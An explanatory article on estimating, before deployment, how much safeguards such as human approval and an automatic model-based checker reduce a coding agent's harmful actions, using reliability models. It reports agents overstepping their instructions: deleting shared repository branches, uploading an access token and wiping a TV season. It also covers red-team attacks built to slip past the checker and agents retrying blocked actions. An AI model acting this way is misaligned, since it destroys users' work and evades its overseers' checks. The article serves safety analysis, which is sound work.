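# Predicting the effect of AI safeguards at design time through simulation and sensitivity analysis

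## What is being predicted, and why before deployment?

Design-time prediction of AI safeguards means estimating, before an AI system goes into use, how much its safeguards will reduce its failures. A safeguard, which some engineers call a "safety mechanism", is a part added to a system to prevent, detect or contain failures of an AI component. Examples include input filters, output checks, human review and a second model that repeats the work of the first. Analysts usually make the estimate with an architecture model, which describes a system's components, how they connect and how they fail, and lets the analyst compute a figure for the whole system.

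A convenient example is a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer to carry out a programming task. Coding agents sometimes run the wrong commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from within Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The oldest safeguard is to have a person approve each command before it runs. Anthropic later added an automatic checker, a second model that reads the user's messages and the proposed command, and blocks the command if it looks destructive or goes beyond what the user authorised. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the person goes back to approving commands.

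File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without the checker because Anthropic judged them low-risk and easy to reverse. The protection therefore depends on both the coverage, which is the share of harmful actions that reach the safeguards, and the miss probability, which is the chance that a safeguard lets through a harmful action it examines.

### Why estimate so early

*Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2024) gives two reasons for choosing safeguards early: changes to a deployed system can be expensive, and safety-critical systems have to meet strict quality requirements. Stecklein's NASA conference paper on aerospace projects, such as military aircraft and small communications satellites, supports the first reason. If fixing a requirements error costs 1 unit while engineers are writing the requirements, fixing the same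 error costs 3 to 8 units in the design phase and 29 to more than 1,500 units once the system is operating.

Software may be different. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols et al., 2016) looked for the same escalation in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed to fix an issue later. A checker on a coding agent is software, so we can't assume that adding one after release costs a thousand times more. But the study measured the effort of the repair, not the damage a fault does before someone repairs it. With AI agents that damage is the larger worry, because fixing the agent may not undo it. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in October 2026 an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire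 season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work.

Testing the finished system works well for common failures, but takes too long for rare ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the rule of thumb that if a system runs for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the level required in aviation for catastrophic failures, would take around 115,000 years of testing. Few AI products need to be that safe, but the arithmetic explains why engineers want to compute a system's failure rate from facts about its parts.

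Engineers have wanted to predict reliability before building equipment since the 1940s. Electronic tubes were the least reliable parts of wartime electronics, and, as Peter, Das and Pecht recount in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, the push to specify reliability in advance created a need to estimate it before the equipment existed. This need led to MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook of failure rates for electronic parts. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* ties the birth of the discipline to a 1957 report known as AGREE, and traces a shift over the next two decades from single components to whole systems. Probabilistic risk assessment applies to whole systems. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and compute the probability of each from the failure rates of parts and people. The landmark example was the 1975 Reactor Safety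 Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published to estimate the risk from commercial reactors. Space agencies also adopted the method. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* recommends a fresh assessment at the start of each major design phase, when engineers can still change the design cheaply in response to a finding. Scheerer's dissertation extends model-based reliability prediction to systems with AI components.

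### Two measures of benefit

The benefit of a safeguard can mean either the failure rate without the safeguard minus the rate with it (a difference), or the rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it (a risk ratio). A risk ratio of 0.1 means a tenfold reduction in the failure rate. A designer can often estimate the ratio while having almost no idea of the difference.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared human reviewers with an automatic checker. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, where they approved the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. If every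 dangerous command reaches the checker, its risk ratio is therefore about 0.11, compared with 0.86 for the human reviewers. Calculating these ratios didn't require knowing how often real agents issue dangerous commands, because the experimenters inserted the commands themselves.

Suppose a company's agents run a million commands a month. If 1,000 of them are dangerous, the checker stops about 890. If only one is dangerous, the checker stops 0.89 on average. The ratio is 0.11 in both cases, but the case for installing the checker is weaker in the second, because the checker also blocks harmless actions. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic, which would be roughly 4,000 blocks in a million commands. After most of these, the agent only has to retry. Those retries are well worth accepting to prevent 890 harmful actions, but may not be to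 prevent one.

The underlying rate cancels out of the ratio only under certain conditions, one of which is that the harmful actions in the test resemble those in real use. Anthropic tested the earlier version of its checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the checker missed 17 percent of them. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. These ratios differ by a factor of about three, so a designer who picks the wrong test set will be wrong by that factor.

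The safeguard must also not change how many dangerous commands the agent attempts each month. Anthropic reports that people let the agent work for longer stretches with the checker switched on, and that business customers who adopted it submit about 25 percent more code changes. More work means more commands, and presumably more dangerous ones, so a company that cuts its failures per command by a factor of nine could see its failures per month fall by a smaller factor.

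### Chance, unknown values and missing pieces

A forecast can go wrong for three quite different reasons, and collecting more data cures only one of them.

Risk analysts call chance variation aleatory uncertainty. If a checker has a miss probability of exactly 11 percent and checks exactly 1,000 dangerous commands in a month, the expected number of misses is 110, but 95 or 125 would not be surprising. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes this kind of uncertainty as irreducible because more data can improve the estimate of the probability but can't remove the variability. An architecture model handles this variation well because it is built from probabilities.

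In practice, nobody knows that the miss probability is exactly 11 percent. The 17 percent figure for real oversteps comes from nine misses out of 52, and with so small a sample the true value could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. This is called parameter uncertainty, and more data do reduce it. Where data are missing, an analyst can try different values and see whether the answer changes. Sensitivity analysis and interval analysis do this systematically.

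Neither method helps with something the model leaves out. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this completeness uncertainty in their NRC report, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, and divide it into two kinds. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, an analyst might leave out harmful edits inside the project folder, which bypass the checker, and can then work out a worst case for them. Other omissions are failures nobody thought of. Drouin and colleagues point to safety margins for these, because no calculation can bound them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that many failures of complex systems come from unforeseen interactions between components that are each working correctly. Even accurate failure rates for each component don't account for these interactions.

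Drouin and colleagues also keep a separate category, model uncertainty, for doubts about a model's form, such as whether a human reviewer's miss rate should be constant. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A model that gives the reviewer one fixed miss probability can't represent this fatigue, however precisely that probability is estimated. For someone choosing safeguards, an error in the model's form has much the same effect as an omission.

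Gaps in a risk analysis matter most for new systems. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) note that the first few flights of a new launch technology are relatively risky because of failure modes that engineers did not know about or had underestimated. They doubt that better analysis alone can remove this early risk, and they advise learning from operating experience as fast as possible.

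### Absolute rates and rankings

A prediction can be absolute, such as "this agent will take one harmful action per 100,000 commands", or it can rank two designs, such as "this agent will do less harm with the automatic checker than with a human approver". Evidence that supports a ranking is often far too weak to support an absolute rate, and the history of WASH-1400 shows the consequences of treating the two alike.

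The NRC at first promoted the study's figures as a realistic measure of reactor risk. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis then checked the calculations and could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. But it concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because the data were limited and partly because the study could not quantify failures with a common cause. The NRC accepted this and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable (NRC, 1979). It still allowed its staff to use the estimates for "relative comparisons of alternative designs or requirements", provided they explicitly took account of the review group's criticisms.

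A model can rank two designs correctly even when its estimates for each are wrong. If the designs share most of their parts, most of the model's errors affect both. If the estimated rate of dangerous commands is off by a factor of 100, it is off by the same factor for both designs, and their order doesn't change. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker blocked 800 commands that a human approved, while humans blocked 6 that the checker allowed. No plausible error about how often agents misbehave could reverse that difference.

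An experiment can predict which safeguard is better more reliably than it can predict by how much. In the experiment, the checker let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the human reviewers did. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker, a ratio of nearly 0.4. The two comparisons measure different things, because the experiment counted planted commands, while the second counted sessions that had already attracted suspicion, from users who may have chosen for themselves between manual approval and the checker. The checker did better in both, but applying the experiment's factor of eight to flagged sessions would have greatly overstated its advantage.

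Rankings become unreliable when the designs depend on different unknowns. A sandbox is a sealed environment in which the agent's commands cannot reach anything valuable. Its effectiveness depends on how often users open holes in it because a task needs network access, whereas the checker's depends on its miss probability. An error in one of these estimates does not offset an error in the other. Even when the ranking is reliable, the absolute rate is still needed to decide whether the better design is good enough to release.

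### Why AI components are harder than hardware

Reliability engineers traditionally give a component a constant failure rate. They observe many similar valves or pumps, count the failures, and divide by the hours of operation. Even for hardware, this method was less reliable than it seemed. Peter and colleagues argue that the constant rates in MIL-HDBK-217 did not account for how parts actually fail. They mention one revision in which engineers extended a model for a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip and got a predicted average time between failures of 13 seconds. Youngblood and Dezfuli make a milder criticism, that failure data, even from long experience, are not "constants of nature", and that anyone who applies them to a new system has to justify doing so.

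It is hard to say what a constant failure rate would describe for a learned component. A language model fails on particular inputs rather than by wearing out, so its failure rate depends on both the model and the inputs it receives. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that AI systems often work in settings that no one can fully specify, and that these settings drift, bringing conditions the designers never considered. A tiny change in the input, in some cases to a single pixel of an image, can also change a neural network's output, so good results on one set of inputs are limited evidence about performance on similar inputs.

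Some of those inputs come from people looking for weak spots, so a safeguard's failure rate, unlike a pump's, can change as adversaries learn. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out what Anthropic's checker would miss. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against reading the 7 percent as the rate on real traffic, since the attacks were built to find failures. Ordinary users can also bypass a safeguard without meaning any harm. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks, which makes the checker's miss probability irrelevant in those sessions.

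The last difficulty is that engineers cannot make up for thin test data by inspecting an AI component's design, as they can for conventional critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a result from Bayesian statistics: if engineers are already 95 percent confident, from studying a system's design and construction, that it contains no faults, then n hours of running without failure justify expecting about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, n hours without failure give only even odds of getting through the next n. Engineers cannot reach that confidence for a machine-learning component, because it gets its behaviour from training on a limited set of examples and its internals are too opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should place little trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards whose reliability they can establish by conventional means. Claude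 Code's checker doesn't meet that standard because it is itself a language model, and its miss probability is as hard to establish as the failure rate of the agent it monitors.

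## How does an architecture model turn component failure rates into a system figure?

Once a designer has estimates of all the failure rates, even doubtful ones, turning them into a figure for the whole system is mostly multiplication and addition. Suppose a coding agent attempts harmful actions at a rate of h = 0.001 per task. A share c = 0.95 of these actions reaches two checks, and the rest take a route that neither check covers, such as an edit inside the project folder. The first check misses a harmful action with probability m1 = 0.1, and the second with probability m2 = 0.2. These values are hypothetical, though 0.1 is close to the miss rate that Anthropic found for its checker on planted commands.

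### Event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what can happen next. Nuclear engineers use event trees for accidents such as a loss of coolant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that the tree splits wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail, and that each path ends in an outcome such as core damage or safe shutdown. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. In the example, the starting event is a harmful action, which can take four paths.

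| What happens to the harmful action | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses both checks | 1 − 0.95 | 0.050 | Harm |
| Check 1 catches it | 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.855 | Blocked |
| Check 1 misses it, check 2 catches it | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.076 | Blocked |
| Both checks miss it | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.019 | Harm |

The probabilities of the two harmful paths add up to a risk ratio of 0.069, so the two checks cut the rate of harmful actions by a factor of about 14. The formula for the risk ratio is (1 − c) + c·m1·m2, or equivalently 1 − c(1 − m1·m2).

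The weak point is the last row, which should strictly use the chance that check 2 misses an action *that check 1 has already missed*. Using 0.2 assumes that those actions are no harder for check 2 to catch than any others. If both checks tend to miss the same things, 0.069 is too low, and the error can be large. The calculation also assumes that every harmful action is equally likely to reach the checks and equally hard to spot.

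### Why the choice of measure matters

Without the checks, harmful actions take effect at rate h, or 0.001 per task. With them, the rate is 0.069h, or about 7 in every 100,000 tasks. The risk ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, is 0.069 for any h, but the absolute rate is proportional to h. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly separates the chance that an AI system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm, and compares the second to the failure probability of a barrier in reliability engineering.

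The cancellation works for the rate per task, but not for every measure a designer might care about. One exception is the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 63 percent, without the checks and 1 − (1 − 0.000069)^1000, or about 7 percent, with them, a ratio of 0.11. The expected number of harmful actions still falls from 1 to 0.069. The ratio of the chances is higher because an unprotected agent sometimes commits two or three harmful actions in the same 1,000 tasks, and these count only once. Over 10,000 tasks, an unprotected agent is almost certain to do harm at least once and a protected one has about a 50 percent chance, so the ratio rises to 0.5.

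The same two checks, with the same miss probabilities, therefore reduce the risk fourteenfold, ninefold or by half, and all three figures are correct. The expected number of harmful actions is the right measure if each one destroys an afternoon's work, but the chance of at least one matters more if a single leaked password could ruin the company. The calculation then depends on h again, so the designer needs an estimate of it.

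### Fault trees

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is the NRC's manual on the method. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

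NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) has an example with the same logic as the two checks, in which two valves, A and B, sit on a pipe. Water reaches the far end by mistake only if the source releases it, A lets it through *and* B lets it through. The handbook also has a tree for the opposite fault, "no flow", where any one of three failures is enough, so OR gates replace the AND gates. Similarly, a harmful action has to get past both AI checks, but a harmless action is blocked if either check makes a mistake. If each check independently blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, the two together block almost 0.8 percent. A designer who draws only the tree for harmful actions will overlook this increase and conclude that more checks are always better.

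From the finished tree, software extracts the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The example has two of these:

- the agent attempts a harmful action, and the action bypasses the checks;
- the agent attempts a harmful action, and both checks miss it.

The usual shortcut is to add the probabilities of the cut sets. Here that gives 0.00005 + 0.00002 = 0.00007 per task, slightly above the exact 0.000069, because the sum double-counts actions that bypass the checks and would have fooled both anyway. This error hardly matters when the probabilities are small, but it does when they are large. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) includes a simplified tree for a drone crashing into a person, with three possible causes: a damaged rotor (0.7), a miscalculation (0.2) and lost messages (0.5). Adding them gives 1.4, which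 can't be a probability. If the causes are independent, the correct figure is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88.

The inputs can be failure rates over time or failure probabilities per demand. For a part that can fail while running, analysts usually start from a constant failure rate λ and compute the chance of failure within time t as 1 − e^(−λt), which assumes that the part does not age. For a relief valve that has to open when the pressure rises, NASA instead uses a probability of failure per demand. The miss probability of an AI check is also a probability per demand, so analysts can use it without assuming that a language model fails at a constant hourly rate. They do have to assume that demands are similar to one another.

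The AND and OR gates in a standard fault tree cannot express the order of events, so they cannot represent Claude Code's rule about three blocks in a row. Dynamic fault trees add gates for sequence and timing, but they are harder to calculate.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. The example has one variable for whether the action reaches the checks, one for each check and one for harm. The diagram shows the independence assumption as a missing arrow between the checks, and an analyst who doubts the assumption can add the arrow and fill in a larger table.

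The network gives 0.069 again, but it can also infer the likely cause of a failure. If a harmful action gets through, the chance that it bypassed both checks is 0.050/0.069, or 72 percent, so an investigator should examine the uncovered routes before looking for a fault in either check.

In *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) used Bayesian networks to compare designs that contain machine-learning components, a method they call MUDD (Modeling Uncertainty During Design). Their test case was the part of a self-driving car that interprets camera images for the software that plans the next manoeuvre. It detects objects, assigns every pixel to a category and estimates depth. They compared an "end-to-end" design, in which the three tasks share one neural network for the first stage of processing, with a component-based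 design, in which each task has its own network.

MUDD tracks epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data, and stochastic uncertainty, which comes from random noise in the surroundings. In the end-to-end design, a single epistemic variable feeds all three tasks, so one gap in the training data can weaken them all. To fill in the probability tables, Serban and colleagues ran the networks on a set of test images and recorded the uncertainty of each network's output. They set the threshold for "high" uncertainty at the lowest value found on any image the network got wrong, and used the share of images above that threshold as the probability in the table.

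Serban and colleagues then assumed that noise was disturbing the depth estimate. The probability that planning would be uncertain was about 10 percent lower for the component-based design. But this ranking depended on how strongly noise affects the depth estimate, which they expressed as a probability and varied from 0 to 1. The component-based design did better up to about 0.7, and the end-to-end design did better above it. They suggest the component-based design for restricted settings such as a warehouse, where random events are rare.

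The 10 percent figure needs some caution because some of the difference between the designs may come from how they were modelled. In the component-based design, the table sets the probability that planning is uncertain at 0.34 if one task is uncertain, 0.66 if two are and 1 if all three are. These values look like simple thirds rather than measurements, and Serban and colleagues describe the rules for filling the tables as heuristics. In the end-to-end design, planning depends directly on only one of the three tasks. The method also relies on the networks' own uncertainty estimates, so a network that is wrong but confident on a new kind of scene counts as having low uncertainty.

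### Markov chains

Bayesian networks do not allow loops, which are common in software. For example, an agent writes some code, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. Loops like this can be modeled with a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next.

*A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) models the reliability of programs made of modules. Cheung observed that a program with known faults can still be reliable for users who never use the faulty parts, so reliability depends on the users as well as the code. The model therefore needs two sets of numbers: the reliability R_i of each module, and the probability P_ij that module i passes control to module j, measured from actual use.

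Cheung's model combines them in a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is R_i × P_ij, the chance that module i works *and* then passes control to module j. Two final states, success and failure, absorb every run. Module i leads to failure with probability 1 − R_i, and only the last module can lead to success. Li, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Software Architecture-Based Reliability Prediction for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give such a matrix for a small news website with two servers:

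| From | Balancer | Server 1 | Server 2 | Database | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.9993 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| Balancer | 0 | 0.5095 | 0.4856 | 0 | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Server 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9992 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Server 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9983 | 0 | 0.0017 |
| Database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9992 | 0.0008 |

The balancer, which shares requests between the servers, has a reliability of 0.9951 and sends about 51 percent of them to server 1, which gives the entry 0.5095. This system has no loops, so the success probability is the sum over the two routes: 0.9993 × (0.5095 × 0.9992 + 0.4856 × 0.9983) × 0.9992 = 0.9924. In another configuration, three servers work on every request at once and all of them have to succeed. The same calculation gives 0.9886, so the failure probability rises by half, from 0.0076 to 0.0114. Most of that increase comes from needing all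 three servers to succeed, because the failure probability is only 0.0083 if they share the requests instead.

Loops create infinitely many routes, whose probabilities can be summed with matrix algebra. Let M be the part of the matrix covering moves between modules, leaving out success and failure. M gives the probabilities of getting from one module to another in one step, M² in two steps, and so on. The infinite sum I + M + M² + … equals (I − M)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each module. The system's reliability is the entry in the first row and last column multiplied by the reliability of the last module.

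A loop can change the running example considerably. Suppose that an agent whose harmful action has been blocked tries another version of it with probability 0.5, and otherwise gives up. Each attempt is blocked with probability 0.931, so the expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − 0.931 × 0.5), or 1.87. Each attempt has a 0.069 chance of getting through, which makes the chance of eventual harm 0.129, nearly double the original figure. In *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?*, Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur (2000) point out that Cheung's approach differs in its treatment of loops from models that follow individual paths through a program and cut them off. A path model that stopped after one retry would give a 0.101 chance of harm.

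Cheung's model makes strong assumptions, including that any module failure is a failure of the whole system. Designers can relax this assumption by treating a module and its backups as one block. In *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, Wang, Pan and Chen calculate the block's reliability as one minus the product of its members' failure probabilities. For the two checks, that is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, again assuming that they fail independently. Wang and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities do not depend on the modules' reliability. This is doubtful for an AI agent, since one that has misread its instructions will probably act differently from one that has understood them.

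The Markov assumption is that the next step depends only on the current state. In the retry example, the agent learns nothing from being blocked and the checks are no stricter the second time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Cheung's kind of model to logs of language-model agents and includes tests of this assumption. The method sorts the steps in a log into states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, then counts the moves between them. One test compares the predicted and recorded times to success. Another checks whether the model fits better if the next step may depend on the last two states. On 15 sets of artificial logs with this longer memory, the timing test never rejected the assumption, while the memory test rejected it every time. Apparently a chain can predict the time to success quite accurately and still have the wrong structure.

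On artificial logs for seven agent frameworks, the fitted chains predicted, to within 5.3 percentage points, the share of runs that would succeed in a given number of steps. But the researchers generated those logs from Markov chains, so the result does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Some systems have no convenient formula. For example, a reviewer's attention might decline with every prompt, the checker might hand control back after three blocks in a row, and the agent might change tactics after each block. A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model of the system many times, drawing random numbers for each chance event, and counts how often harm results. It can include almost any rule that a programmer can write down.

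However, measuring rare failures by simulation takes many runs. In the running example, 10,000 simulated tasks would produce 0.69 harmful outcomes on average, and about half of such simulations would produce none. A million tasks would produce about 69, give or take 8. Starting each run at the harmful action instead of at the task is much more efficient, and is possible because h cancels from the risk ratio. Then 10,000 runs produce about 690 harmful outcomes, give or take 25, and the estimated ratio will usually fall between 0.064 and 0.074. Importance sampling extends this idea by making rare events more common in the simulation and then adjusting the result to correct for their increased frequency.

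Analysts can also draw the *parameters* at random to represent their uncertainty about them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage per success. Human experts, or language models standing in for them, gave a range for each factor. On each run, the simulation drew a value from every range, and the runs together gave a distribution of possible annual damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. More runs reduce the sampling error but can't correct a range that the experts got wrong.

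Building the model is often more work than running it, but engineers have usually already described the system in their design diagrams. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (Nagy, Graics and colleagues, 2020) reuses those diagrams. Its example is a slightly altered version of a real electronic power-steering unit, which has two controllers with three sensors each. A sensor can shut down, which the controller always notices, or drift, seeming to work but giving wrong readings. If two of a controller's sensors drift, they outvote the good one and the car may steer itself. If both controllers stop, the driver only loses power assistance.

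The engineers had drawn the behaviour of these parts as statecharts, diagrams of the states that a component can be in and the events that move it between them. Nagy and colleagues connected the statecharts into a model of the whole unit. The drawing tools could not express chance, so the failure distributions of the hardware went into a separate table. A generated program then does the following in each run:

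1. It draws a failure time for every way in which every hardware part can fail.
2. It sorts these failures into chronological order.
3. It feeds them one at a time into the connected statecharts until the unit reaches a failed state, and records which state and when.

After 10,000 runs, the distribution of failure times closely matched the one from a hand-built fault tree. The fault tree needed 92 gates even for a simplified version of the behaviour, and it could not represent the full diagnostics. Listing every state was also infeasible because the unit has roughly 10^20 states. The simulation took 21 seconds on an ordinary PC, and 90 seconds for an enlarged version with 48 sensors. The Palladio tools, which Scheerer extended to AI components, also compute reliability from a design model.

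The match with the fault tree is evidence that the program calculates correctly, but not that its results hold for real steering units, because both models assume the same failure rates for the parts. The program also draws all the failure times before the simulated unit starts running, so nothing the unit does can affect when its parts fail. Nagy and colleagues planned to remove this restriction. A model of a coding agent would almost certainly have to remove it, because a blocked agent may try something else.

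## What has been shown for systems built around an AI component?

A fault tree or a Markov chain needs a failure rate for every component, and a neural network doesn't come with one. The most direct attempt to work around this is Scheerer's dissertation, defended in Karlsruhe in May 2023. Scheerer and Reussner had presented a forerunner, *Reliability Prediction of Self-Adaptive Systems Managing Uncertain AI Black-Box Components*, at a software engineering symposium in 2021. The dissertation's networks are small by 2026 standards, but Scheerer printed most of the numbers behind the predictions, so a reader can redo the arithmetic and see which results hold under different assumptions.

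### A table in place of a failure rate

A neural network in a self-driving car might compute the steering angle from camera images. While the car is moving, no other part of it can check whether the network's last output was right, since a part that could compute the right angle would make the network unnecessary. Scheerer calls this the hidden state problem. However, the car can usually detect whether an image is dark or blurred, and its designers can measure beforehand how well the network performs on such images.

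Scheerer therefore gives the network a sensitivity model, a table of its success probability under each combination of input conditions. Designers can fill in the table from tests, or ask an expert if they have no test data. The prediction then takes five steps:

1. Engineers describe the system in the Palladio Component Model, a modelling language for software architectures. The description covers the components, the connections between them, the computer each one runs on and the way people use the system. It also includes failure probabilities for the ordinary software, the hardware and the network links.
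2. They add a safeguard as a template. An engineer marks the AI component, and the software rewrites the architecture around it.
3. They attach the sensitivity model to the AI component.
4. For each combination of conditions, the software takes the AI component's failure probability from the table and computes the probability that the whole system succeeds.
5. It adds up these results, weighting each by how often its conditions occur.

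In symbols, the last step is P(system succeeds) = Σ P(conditions) × P(system succeeds | conditions).

Scheerer built templates for two safeguards, which change different parts of this sum. The first is a filter that cleans up the input before it reaches the AI component. It changes the weights, because fewer blurred images reach the network, but not the network's probability of success on a blurred image. The second is redundancy, in which several independently developed networks process the same input and a further component combines their answers. Redundancy requires a new sensitivity model, which the designers have to measure by running the combined networks on test data. The method only translates a known improvement in the component into an improvement in the system, so it can't predict from the tables for two networks how well they would perform together.

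The table also grows quickly as conditions are added. Two levels of blur and three of brightness make six combinations, but ten conditions with three levels each would make 59,049. Scheerer suggests sampling the most likely combinations, which saves computing time, but the designers must still find test data for each combination sampled.

### The steering study

Scheerer tried the method on Rambo and Chauffeur, the networks that came second and third in a Udacity competition to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. The redundant version ran both networks and averaged their answers. For comparison, Scheerer added two hypothetical networks, one always right and one always wrong.

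The test set had 5,614 images, each with the correct steering angle. Scheerer altered them using image changes from DeepTest, a tool that searches for errors in driving networks. Scheerer blurred about a third of the images, chosen at random, made another third lighter or darker, and applied both changes to the rest. The competition included no car architecture for the networks, so Scheerer assembled a generic one from the literature, with components for tasks such as localisation, route planning and braking.

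| Steering component | Typical error, undisturbed images | Predicted system reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 0.0577 | 0.9170 |
| Chauffeur with blur filter | 0.0577 | 0.9183 |
| Rambo | 0.0568 | 0.9242 |
| Rambo with blur filter | 0.0568 | 0.9249 |
| Both networks, averaged | 0.0422 | 0.9372 |
| Perfect network | 0 | 0.9798 |

The last row assumes perfect steering, and the model still predicts that the car fails 2 percent of the time because its other components fail. No safeguard around the steering network could therefore add more than 0.0628 to Chauffeur's figure. Averaging the two networks adds 0.0202, about a third of that limit, while the filter adds 0.0013. A designer could learn from this, before building anything else, that the filter is hardly worth adding.

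Scheerer assumed that the blur filter always removes all the blur and that neither the filter nor the component that averages the answers ever fails, which favors both safeguards. If a failed filter stopped the whole system, one failure in about 700 uses would cancel the filter's benefit to Chauffeur. If the averaging component failed about 2 percent of the time, the redundant version would be no better than Chauffeur alone.

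The weights are also assumptions. Scheerer assumed that 30 percent of images are blurred, and that 30 percent are dark, 40 percent normal and 30 percent too bright. No choice of weights could change the ranking of the networks, because Rambo beats Chauffeur under all six combinations of blur and brightness, and the averaged pair beats Rambo under all six.

On dark images, the predicted system reliability with Chauffeur is 0.9188 when the image is blurred and 0.9144 when it is sharp. For a car that drives only at night, the method would therefore predict that a filter that removes blur perfectly does slight harm. Blur seems unlikely to improve the network's steering in the dark. A simpler explanation is that Scheerer assigned the disturbances at random, so the dark blurred images and the dark sharp ones show different stretches of road, and one group may have been easier to steer by. Each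 group has only about 900 images. Such chance differences between groups could also account for all of the filter's overall benefit of 0.0013, so the study doesn't establish that the filter helps. Applying every disturbance to every image would have avoided the problem.

### What counts as a success

A steering angle is never exactly right, so someone has to decide how large an error makes a failure. Scheerer didn't set a limit for single images. Instead, the success probability for each combination of conditions comes from the network's typical error under those conditions:

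success probability = 1 − error / (λ × average error)

The error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and the correct angle. The average error, 0.0522, is the mean of the errors for Chauffeur, Rambo and the pair on undisturbed images. The constant λ can be chosen freely, and Scheerer set it to 20. Chauffeur's error on undisturbed images is 0.0577, so its success probability is 1 − 0.0577 / (20 × 0.0522) = 0.945. The formula gives zero if the error is larger than λ times the average.

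Other values of λ give very different reliabilities from the same measurements:

| λ | Chauffeur | Both, averaged | Benefit of redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.838 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

The redundant version always performs better, but its benefit doubles whenever λ halves. Scheerer's choice of λ = 20 is also lenient. The dissertation scales steering angles so that the largest possible turn to either side is 1, and at this λ the success probability reaches zero only when the typical error is 1.04. A network with a typical error of 0.2, more than three times Chauffeur's, would still have a success probability of 0.81.

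The risk ratio depends less on λ than the difference does. In the first three rows, the pair's failure probability is 0.73 times Chauffeur's, because λ cancels when one probability is divided by the other, leaving only the ratio of the two typical errors. For the whole car, the ratio changes slightly, from 0.76 with λ at 20 to 0.72 with λ at 10, because the other components still fail at their own rate.

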